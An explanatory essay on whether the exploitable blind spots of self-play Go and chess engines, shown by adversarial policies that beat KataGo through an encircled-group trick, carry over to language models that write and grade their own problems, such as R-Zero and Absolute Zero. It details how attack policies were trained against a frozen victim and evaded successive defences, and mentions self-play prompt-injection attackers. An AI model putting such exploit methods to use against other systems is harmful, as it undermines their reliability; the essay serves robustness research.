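# Do the blind spots of self-play game engines carry over to language models trained by self-play?

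## What went wrong in Go and chess, and what carrying over would mean

Self-play trains a computer program using opponents, partners, problems or grades that come from the program itself or from copies trained alongside it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human by playing against itself, and many of the strongest later Go programs use its method. Developers now apply related methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which may set themselves problems, grade their own answers or argue with copies of themselves.

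In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat the best public Go program almost every time, even though the opponent played so badly that amateurs could beat it. The program had a blind spot, which here means a set of inputs on which a model that is strong on average fails reliably, and which an adversary can reach on purpose. Whether self-play also leaves such blind spots in language models is an open question.

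### How a program learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

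KataGo, which David Wu created and published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attack on it appeared. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A model seen as a rule for choosing its next move is called a policy. Before each move, KataGo also searches a branching tree of possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the branches that look promising. Each step of the search is called a "visit". Because the search looks ahead, it usually improves on the network's first guess.

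The program chooses moves for both sides with the same network until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the outcome of the search, and its estimated chance of winning towards the actual result. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

This loop needs no human games. The opponent improves as fast as the program does, which explains much of the method's success. But the program learns only from positions that two copies of itself choose to play into, plus those reached through a little built-in randomness.

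### An opponent trained to beat one program

Self-play could reasonably be expected to produce programs that are hard to exploit, because idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation on KataGo, which they chose because they expected it to be an unusually difficult target.

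The attackers froze the network of one copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary worked much like KataGo, with a few changes. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not to imitate it. When its search reached a position where the victim was to move, it used the victim's network to choose the move. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not read its weights, the same access as anyone who can run a copy of the program. A network with random weights loses nearly every game to KataGo and learns little from it, so the adversary first trained against an early, weak version. Each time it won often enough, it moved on, first to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

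The adversary's first winning strategy exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer scoring rules it got no points for the contested area. Wang and colleagues patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, then ran the attack again.

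Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

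The adversary is a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. During a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This circle is the best evidence that the adversary exploits a particular defect in KataGo, because a program that played better Go than KataGo would have beaten the amateurs too.

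### The encircled group

The adversary's wins follow a pattern. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo is coming to dominate, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that connect into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary loosely surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary then fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of this sequence and often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189, with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find.

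Small edits to the board show that the ring itself affects KataGo's evaluation. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in such a position. This broke the ring without changing the best next moves or the safety of any group, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

Wu offered an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that presents the attack to a general audience. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that in each layer, every point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass from stone to stone over many layers. The easiest way for such a network to count liberties is to pass running totals along the group. For example, three liberties further east plus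 one here gives a total of four to pass west. This works if the group is shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin, but on a ring the totals can travel round and the same liberties can be counted two or three times, so a group with only a few liberties left looks safe. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

Other programs share the fault. The adversary had never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, two programs of the AlphaZero type, and its search modelled them as if they were KataGo. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while the best human players almost never beat such programs. Wu tested both programs and a third, MiniGo, on positions he entered by hand, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. He suspected that the adversary's win rates were low mostly because its moves were so closely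 fitted to KataGo.

People can use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same public server, and won again after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai the same way. Finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, but using it takes almost none, and one person can explain the idea to another.

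### Narrow coverage and brittle concepts

Wu's account combines two problems that need different fixes. The first is narrow coverage, which means that self-play rarely or never produces certain situations for the model to train on. The second is a brittle concept, which is a learned rule that works on the cases seen in training but fails on unusual cases of the same idea.

An example with invented numbers shows why coverage matters much more against an adversary than in ordinary play. Suppose a program misjudges one kind of position and loses whenever it comes up, which happens once in 100 million games of self-play. A run of 100 million games would contain about one example to learn from, and fixing the fault would raise the program's average win rate by at most a hundred-millionth, far too little for a developer to measure. Training would therefore do little to correct the fault, but an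 adversary who could steer nine games in ten into that kind of position would win all of those games.

The real figure for rings is less extreme. Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in serious doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, rare enough that one in a professional game makes news in the Go world.

Narrow training coverage seems to explain the passing trick almost by itself. Over 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's network, which had trained on games of this kind, predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the positions were too unlike the games KataGo had trained on.

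A faulty concept also contributes to the failure on rings. The correct rule for liberties counts the distinct empty points that touch a group. The shortcut adds up contributions along the group's branches without recording which points it has already counted, which makes it easier to compute. The two rules agree on nearly every group in normal play. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a routine that walks through a network of nodes and forget to mark the ones visited. The routine works until the network contains a loop. Narrow coverage let the brittle concept survive in Go because the training games contained almost no rings, so training rarely penalized the shortcut.

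Gaps in coverage and failures to learn a concept can also occur separately. A ladder is a chase across the board in which each side has only one move worth making at a time, and it is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Yet Go programs misread ladders, some even with thousands of search visits per move, and KataGo handles them because its network receives the output of a hand-written ladder reader. Certain very complicated openings were another known weakness, and KataGo improved at them after a large collection of variations was added to its training data. I read the openings as a gap in coverage that examples could fill and the ladders as a concept that practice alone did not teach, though neither case was a controlled experiment.

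### Three attempts at a repair

If KataGo mishandled rings only because it had too few of them in its training data, adding more should fix the problem. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The old adversary soon stopped beating KataGo.

That is little evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who is free to adapt. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore tested it and two other defences against newly trained adversaries. Strictly, such an adversary starts from random weights and trains against a finished, frozen model to find failures that known attacks do not show. Theirs fit this definition slightly loosely, since some continued from the earlier ring attackers and others from a very early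 checkpoint that did not yet use rings. Starting from random weights would presumably have taken more compute.

Their second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained a KataGo network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly within a layer. If convolution caused the neighbour-to-neighbour counting in Wu's account, this change should have removed it. The team trained the new program from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

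| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
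| Nine-round arms race | Separate adversary from the early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, some of which needed little compute. The separate adversary in the arms race used less than 5% of the compute spent training its victim. The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The input to KataGo's network directly marks the moves this rule forbids, so a lack of information about the rule cannot explain the blunder.

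The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move, and that the separate adversary in the arms race won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training on enough attacks might remove the remaining weakness. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, because it took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

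Most of the successful attacks were again rings, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. Wu pointed out in a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* that the separate arms-race adversary and the one that beat the vision transformer both still attack encircling groups. A human player would find these variants barely different and equally easy to handle, but the networks seem to have had to learn each one separately. We would expect this from retraining a network whose concept is brittle. It is hard to explain by poor coverage alone, because nearly a fifth of the training games in the arms race were against an opponent that specialised in rings.

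The cause of this failure is less clear. Convolution cannot be the whole explanation, because the transformer was beaten too. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may have little incentive to explore. However, they reach self-play by elimination, and elsewhere in the paper they allow that deep learning in general may be at fault, or that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. Attacking a program of comparable strength that learned without self-play would settle the matter, but neither Go paper does this.

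### What the chess tests add

Chess researchers have looked for misjudgements differently, by showing an engine two positions that must have the same value and checking whether its evaluations agree. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this with Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style engine, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's value when neither side has pawns or castling rights. Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the turn to move, also leaves the value unchanged. Making a player's only legal move should not change the evaluation, and making the engine's own recommended move should barely change it.

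Leela passed most of the time. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and a gap of more than 0.25 appeared in 0.6% of 200,000 randomly generated boards without pawns. The rates were lower on 400,000 positions from a game database: 0.2% after a recommended move, 0.05% after a forced move and 0.01% after swapping sides. But some gaps were much larger than 0.25. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black that allowed a mating attack. Once the move was played, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero.

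Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new boards from those that fool the engine most, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

The frequency of such errors depends heavily on the set-up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies checks of this kind to language models that evaluate chess positions, reviews the earlier work on engines. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations on every rule they tried. Martin and colleagues then used deeper searches, positions from real games and several versions of the engine Stockfish, and found it much more consistent.

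The chess failures only partly resemble those in Go. In both games, a program far stronger than any human makes rare errors that a novice can recognise, and a deliberate search finds more of them than chance does. But none of these chess studies produced a weak opponent that steers the engine into its errors and wins game after game. Leela failed most often on artificial boards that hardly ever arise in master play, and a failure on a board that no opponent can bring about is more a curiosity than a blind spot. Go has such boards too. Wang and colleagues built one by hand in which Black has a simple guaranteed win, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost it as Black 40% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* also notes that Stockfish broke all four of the rules that Fluri and colleagues tested. Stockfish does not come from the AlphaZero recipe, so breaking these rules does not show that an engine was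 trained by self-play.

Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares the KataGo attack with a method called MADRID, which searches directly for game situations that a trained policy handles badly. MADRID is fast because it needs no adversary network. But to establish a blind spot in the full sense, someone still has to show that an opponent could bring the situation about.

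### Whether the lesson reaches beyond Go

In its report on the defence study, Scientific American asked whether the KataGo attack was a one-off or a sign of weakness in other systems that seem superhuman. The Go researchers lean towards the second view. Wang and colleagues reason that if a target as difficult as KataGo can be beaten, many easier ones will be too, and they conclude that gains in capability do not reliably make systems more robust. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for robustness. Go programs far surpass human players, which language models did not do on many tasks at the time of writing. Attackers can only make legal moves, and because the game is adversarial, learning to play well should include learning to defend. The defenders also knew exactly which attack they had to stop. If robustness fails under those conditions, Tseng and colleagues expect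 it to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

One objection is that the problem is peculiar to Go networks. Wu thought it was general to AlphaZero-style programs with convolutional networks, and said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The transformer's defeat much weakened the argument that convolutional networks were to blame. A narrower objection still holds, because nearly all the reliable attacks exploit errors in judging whether an encircling group is safe, and all of those are in Go. One stubborn defect in one game tells us little about how many others exist or where. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and call for the same attack on strong systems in other games.

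I find the argument from the easy case weaker than it looks because it leaves out coverage, the range of situations a system sees in training. Go is easy for the defender in all the ways cited, but an AlphaZero-style program learns only from its own games, so Go may be close to the worst case on coverage. A language model begins self-play after training on an enormous amount of text that it did not write.

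### What a language model can make for itself

That reading is called pretraining. It is the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text piece by piece. Pretraining gives the model grammar, facts and a wide range of skills before any self-play begins. KataGo starts self-play without such a stage.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. KataGo's loop works this way, with the result of the game as the score. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is also a policy, which chooses the next words.

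The score can come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer exactly, for instance by running code or comparing a number with an answer key. A verifier is the closest equivalent in language to the rules of Go. It works for much of mathematics and programming, but covers only what it tests.

When an answer can't be checked exactly, as with an essay or a piece of advice, developers can use a language model as a judge and its rating of the answer as the reward. The judge's most important mistakes in training are false positives, where it accepts a wrong answer, because training pushes the model towards any kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts.

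A language model can generate several parts of this process for itself. It can write the problems, with one copy acting as proposer and another, the solver, answering them. It can grade its own output. It can also provide the opponents, either as rivals in a debate or as attackers, and developers now train language models against attackers that learn by self-play. Such an attacker may practise prompt injection, which means planting text in material the model will read so that the model follows someone else's instructions.

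KataGo generated its own opponents and positions through self-play, but the rules of Go decided who won each game. A language model that grades its own outputs could also fail by grading them wrongly. This kind of failure could not have occurred in Go, so results from Go should not count as evidence for or against it.

### Three meanings of "carries over"

The claim that Go's blind spots carry over to language models can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence.

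In the weakest sense, the blind spots carry over if an adversary can find failures in a language model trained by self-play. The natural test is to train a new adversary against the model. Testing on cases held out of training cannot replace this, because those cases usually resemble ordinary use, and KataGo would have passed any test made up of ordinary games. But finding failures would show only that the model is imperfect, not whether self-play contributed, because adversaries have also found failures in image classifiers and language models trained without self-play.

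The causal claim, that self-play created the failures or preserved ones the model already had, needs more evidence. Testing it requires a second model with the same pretraining and a similar amount of further training, but no self-play. Adversaries with equal budgets then attack both models. If the self-play model fails more often, or in ways the other does not, self-play is the likely cause. Attacking the model as it was before self-play would also show which failures self-play created and which it preserved. Language models suit this experiment better than Go programs because they can already do a lot before self-play begins, and developers can train the same starting model with and without self-play. By this standard, the causal claim is unproven even for Go.

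The third meaning of "carrying over" is resemblance. The failure in Go had three features: an adversary that was weak at the game found it, it transferred to systems the adversary had never trained against, and it came back in new variants after each repair. A language model weakness with all three would resemble Go's in the ways that matter most to a defender, because an attacker would need little skill and could practise on one model to attack another, and patching known cases would not stop new ones from appearing. The resemblance would not show that the weakness came from self-play, since attacks on image classifiers also transfer from one network to another, and those networks were not trained by self-play.

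## Models that write their own problems, and the problems they never write

KataGo had little practice with encircled groups because they rarely came up when it played against itself. A language model that writes its own practice problems could develop the same kind of gap, because it gets no practice with the kinds of problems it doesn't write.

Whether blind spots carry over depends partly on how training rewards the model for the problems it writes. Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, give a pretrained language model two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Neither uses a collection of problems written by people.

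### One round of training

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write and solve small programming puzzles. Every puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. When it writes a program, it sees a short description and half of the examples, and the program must also produce the correct outputs for the hidden half.

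For puzzles about predicting outputs or finding inputs, the proposer receives a few random puzzles from a store of earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input. The puzzle is valid if the program returns a result without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same result on a second run. Python's result becomes the answer key, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer to its own puzzle. For puzzles about writing programs, the proposer takes a program from the store and writes new inputs and a description for it.

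The solver attempts each new puzzle several times, and the share of correct attempts sets the proposer's reward. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. Training then updates the single network on both roles, making an output more likely if its reward was above the average for that role and type of puzzle, and less likely if it was below.

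The method works well by ordinary measures. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths benchmarks, and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to maths questions in ordinary language, without a program to check the answers. It starts with two copies of the same model and trains them in turn. While the solver stays frozen, the proposer, called the Challenger, writes questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The "success rate" is the share of the ten answers that match it, so it measures agreement and can be high even when every answer is wrong.

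After its update, the proposer writes 8,000 new questions. Huang and colleagues keep those for which the solver's most common answer appears three to seven times in ten attempts, and train the solver to give that answer. The next round begins with the improved solver. Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 42.6 to 49.1.

### How the proposer earns its reward

Let *s* be the solver's success rate on a problem, between 0 and 1. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward for a valid puzzle is 1 − *s*, except that it is 0 when *s* is 0. In R-Zero, the main part of the reward is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, which is highest when half of the answers agree and falls steadily on both sides.

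| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero, before the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The R-Zero entry for a success rate of 0 is theoretical, because at least one of the ten answers always matches the most common one. The lowest possible agreement is therefore 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.2.

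Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the most to a puzzle that the solver gets right only once. These are consistent because the solver usually fails every attempt at a very hard puzzle, which then earns the proposer nothing. If the solver makes ten attempts, each with a chance *q* of success, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. This average peaks at about 0.70, for puzzles that the solver gets right 23% of the time. It is only about 0.09 for puzzles that the solver gets right 1% of the time.

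Neither formula accounts for how much of the subject the problems cover. A proposer that writes a hundred problems from a hundred areas of mathematics can earn the same reward as one that writes a hundred versions of the same algebra problem. If the solver's success rate is 0.5 on every problem, each proposer earns a total of 50 under Absolute Zero's formula and 100 under the main part of R-Zero's.

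R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition from each question's score. The program compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words, and groups those that overlap heavily. The penalty equals the group's share of the batch, so if a quarter of the batch has similar wording, a question of ideal difficulty in that group scores 0.75 instead of 1. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty only detects similar wording within one batch, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing a problem or repeating it in a later batch.

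A reward for difficulty creates some indirect pressure towards variety. Once the solver has mastered a type of problem, its success rate approaches 1 and the proposer earns nothing for writing more of them. The proposer can then earn more by finding a new type of problem, but it can also add a condition to the old type or return to a type that the solver has partly forgotten. The last two options are probably easier for a model that already writes such problems well, so the problems can get steadily harder while their range remains narrow.

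### Failures that earn nothing

A proposer also has a different incentive from the adversary that beat KataGo. That adversary did best when KataGo lost every time, but the proposer in Absolute Zero gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always gets wrong, even though a blind spot would show up in such puzzles.

When the solver gets a question wrong, R-Zero keeps or discards the question depending on how much the solver's answers agree. The filter discards it if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, which makes agreement 1 and the proposer's reward 0, or if it gives ten different wrong answers. If six of the ten answers share the same mistake, the filter keeps the question, and training makes that mistake more likely. A brittle concept would probably often produce the same wrong answer with high confidence, in which case R-Zero would treat the question as too easy. KataGo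 was similarly more than 99% confident while it was losing its ring of stones.

The proposer earns no reward when the solver always fails, because a proposer rewarded for failures alone could fill the training data with puzzles that are out of the solver's reach. For example, a program that scrambles a number thousands of times makes a valid puzzle, but a language model has almost no chance of predicting the result without running the code. This also makes failures harder to interpret than in Go, where a beginner's win against a program that beats professionals is strong evidence that the program made a mistake. When a solver fails a puzzle, someone first has to work out whether it should have been able to solve that puzzle.

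Absolute Zero allows some weaknesses to be corrected. It stores every valid puzzle, whatever reward the proposer earned for it, so the solver can still train on puzzles it always fails. If practice on related puzzles raises the solver's success on one of these from zero to one attempt in ten, the proposer's reward for that puzzle rises from 0 to 0.9. The system can therefore overcome a weakness gradually, starting with problems close to those it can already solve, provided that the proposer writes such problems.

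### Evidence that the problems narrow

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied R-Zero's questions were over five rounds of training. Two measures of repetition, based on how a solver would work the problems out, both rose, while the repetition penalty fell. The penalty alone would suggest that the questions were becoming more varied.

For example, suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the solver has to find how many of each there are. The two numbers must add up to 35, and twice the first plus four times the second must make 94. A problem about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels leads to the same equations and the same answer, 23 and 12. The two problems share few words, so a penalty on similar wording treats them as different, but the second gives the solver no practice at anything new.

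Li and colleagues used a language model to turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names in place of chickens or cars. A second model converted each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs had embeddings close together. The team used the distance between two embeddings to measure how different the required skills were.

As another check, they had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. It judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions to be duplicates at first, and 84% by the end. But GPT-4o was told to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Many teachers would count such questions as separate exercises, so the increase is more informative than the absolute percentages.

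There is fairly good evidence that R-Zero's questions narrowed. The rise in duplicates alone doesn't show this, because the collection of earlier questions grows with every round, which makes a new question more likely to have a close match even if the proposer's range stays the same. But repetition among questions from the same round also rose, which a growing collection does not explain. And under a modified version of the training, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% while the collection kept growing.

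The questions became harder at the same time. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the answer key. The solver from the end of the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from the third. The reward measures how difficult a question is for the current solver, and training on it produced harder questions.

Li and colleagues print five number theory questions, one from each of five rounds, that show how problems can get harder without changing much in form. In each, the solver must find the smallest number with certain properties (a positive integer in four of them, a prime in the other), and the properties become more elaborate over the rounds. Li and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate growing difficulty, and the properties do draw on different facts about numbers, so the examples are weak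 evidence of how common the pattern is.

The first question in the series also shows why checking matters. The task is to find the smallest number *n* such that *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*. No such number exists, because a perfect square always has an odd number of divisors. A majority vote still produces an "answer", and only the filter on agreement could have removed the question.

### Narrowness before any self-play

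Language models also write a limited range of problems when they haven't been trained to propose them. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, compared the queries that several models produced with and without example tasks. They collected 1,000 queries under each condition and used 175 tasks from the Self-Instruct seed pool as a reference. The models seem to have been prompted without any self-play training.

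The comparison used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Identical queries would score 1, and a set split equally among ten completely different kinds would score 10. Without examples, the two best models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1 on their 1,000 queries. The reference collection scored 20.0 with only 175 tasks. When the whole collection served as starting material, the score for 1,000 generated queries rose to 29.1.

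These results complicate the case against self-play, because a proposer may begin with a narrow range from pretraining, before any reward has affected it. The models in this comparison did favour noticeably different kinds of query. So a narrow set of problems at the end of self-play doesn't show that self-play narrowed it. The rise in repetition from round to round in R-Zero is stronger evidence. All the rounds descend from one pretrained model, each continuing from the models trained in the previous round, so differences in pretraining cannot explain a change between rounds. But other kinds of further training might also narrow a proposer's output, so it would be useful to compare R-Zero's proposer with one trained for the same number of steps with a different reward.

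The score also depends on what counts as similar. It measures the spread of meaning across general requests, while R-Diverse measures the skills that maths problems require. A set of queries could cover many topics and still require the same few steps of reasoning, or the reverse.

### Adding breadth to the reward

Li and colleagues added a term for breadth to the reward in R-Diverse, their modified version of R-Zero. R-Diverse stores the questions from all earlier rounds and lowers the proposer's reward when a new question is too similar to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. Both comparisons use embeddings of solution programs, so changing chickens into motorcycles no longer makes a question count as new. The solver also trains on a mixture in which 30% of the problems come from earlier rounds, which should reduce forgetting.

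With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached an average maths score of 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to its starting point. The difference was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model. R-Diverse reached 56.5, while R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and fell to 53.1, still well above its starting score of 49.2.

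For the smaller model, removing the penalty for similarity to earlier questions lowered the score most, to 49.9. The score was 51.2 without the old problems in the solver's training, and 50.5 when questions were compared by wording instead of skills. The varied questions also became harder over the rounds. The solver from the first round answered 55% of that round's questions correctly, but only 41% of those from the fifth.

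Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, treats the same problem as one of coverage. His method, Prism, divides maths into 128 regions using the embeddings of the roughly 12,500 training problems in a public collection. During self-play, it keeps a running count across rounds of how often the proposer has written problems in each region.

The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a bonus for rarity. The difficulty score is 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, falls to 0.375 at 50%, and is 0 below 50% or above 90%. The bonus is 1 + 5*e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the number of visits to the question's region divided by the average across regions. At the ideal difficulty, a question earns about 6 in a region with almost no visits, 2.8 in one with an average number, and 1.2 in one with three times the average. Unlike the formulas of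 Absolute Zero and R-Zero, this one gives the proposer a reason to leave a familiar type of problem before the solver has mastered it.

Prism scored highest on six of seven maths benchmarks in a comparison with five other self-play methods. It beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and by 3.7 on Minerva, a benchmark of scientific problems. Prism also aims at easier problems than R-Zero and restarts the proposer from the latest solver in every round, so these leads don't measure the effect of breadth alone.

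A map of this kind can only reward coverage of the regions it contains. Mishra points out that Prism is not strictly free of outside data, because its map is built from an existing collection. A type of problem missing from that collection would fall into the nearest region and earn no special bonus. The regions are also large, so a proposer could write thousands of counting problems without ever writing the unusual case on which the solver's shortcut fails. The nine-round arms race in Go gives some reason to worry about this, because the networks had to learn new variants of the ring separately even though they had already trained on many rings.

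Under both remedies, the proposer still earns little or nothing when the solver's answers all agree. A question that the solver gets wrong in the same way every time is therefore scored like an easy one, and in Prism it earns 0 however rare its region is. The remedies address narrow coverage more directly than brittle concepts.

Developers can also bring in material from outside the loop. Absolute Zero does a limited version of this by showing the proposer puzzles it wrote earlier and asking for different ones. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt instead, the average maths score of their 7-billion-parameter general model dropped from 38.4 to 33.1. They suggest that the earlier puzzles help the model cover more of the space of possible problems, but they leave an explicit reward for diversity to future work.

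Other systems draw on text or problems that people wrote. In SPICE, which Mishra describes in his review of earlier work, the model retrieves passages from a collection of documents and writes questions about them. R-Few gives the proposer a small set of human-labelled examples. Mishra reports that this delays the point at which progress stops, but pulls the questions towards the topics that people chose. The rise in the Vendi score from about 12 to 29.1 suggests that outside material can greatly widen a proposer's range. The proposer may still neglect whatever the documents leave out, so part of the coverage problem moves to the choice of material.

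### From missing problems to failures

There is much better evidence that the problems become less varied than that the trained solver then fails on the kinds of problems left out.

The closest thing to such evidence is R-Zero's decline after its first few rounds. Huang and colleagues saw it in models of three sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after the first round, while the one with 4 billion improved for three rounds before its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. A solver that keeps training on a few types of problem may get worse at others, which could explain the decline.

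Wrong answer keys could explain it too. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the majority vote was right on 79% of the questions in the first round but only 63% in the third. By then, the solver was being rewarded for wrong answers on more than a third of its training questions. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different kind of self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels for existing problems. Two maths models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points by the third round, but further training helped little or made them worse. The researchers attribute this to errors in the labels.

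R-Diverse helps separate the two explanations because it also relies on majority votes but kept improving. This suggests that narrowness was an important part of the decline. Inaccurate labels may also have contributed, since the older problems that R-Diverse mixes into training may have more accurate labels. But removing these problems lowered performance by 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for removing the similarity penalty, which fits better with narrowness as the larger factor.

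However, a falling average does not establish a blind spot. KataGo was very strong on average when the adversary beat it, and a language model could lose several points on a benchmark without having any type of input on which it reliably fails. The benchmarks also don't test whether an adversary could find such inputs. Li and colleagues measure the narrowing of the questions and the solver's scores separately. To connect them, one would have to show that the scores fell most on the skills the questions no longer covered.

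There is also evidence that solvers improve on problems they never practised. Absolute Zero trained only on programming puzzles, but its coding model gained 15.2 points in maths. R-Zero's maths questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests of general reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2. A pretrained model will therefore not necessarily be bad at a type of problem that is missing from its self-play. KataGo, by contrast, had no training besides self-play, and it misjudged the final positions in the Go passing trick almost every time.

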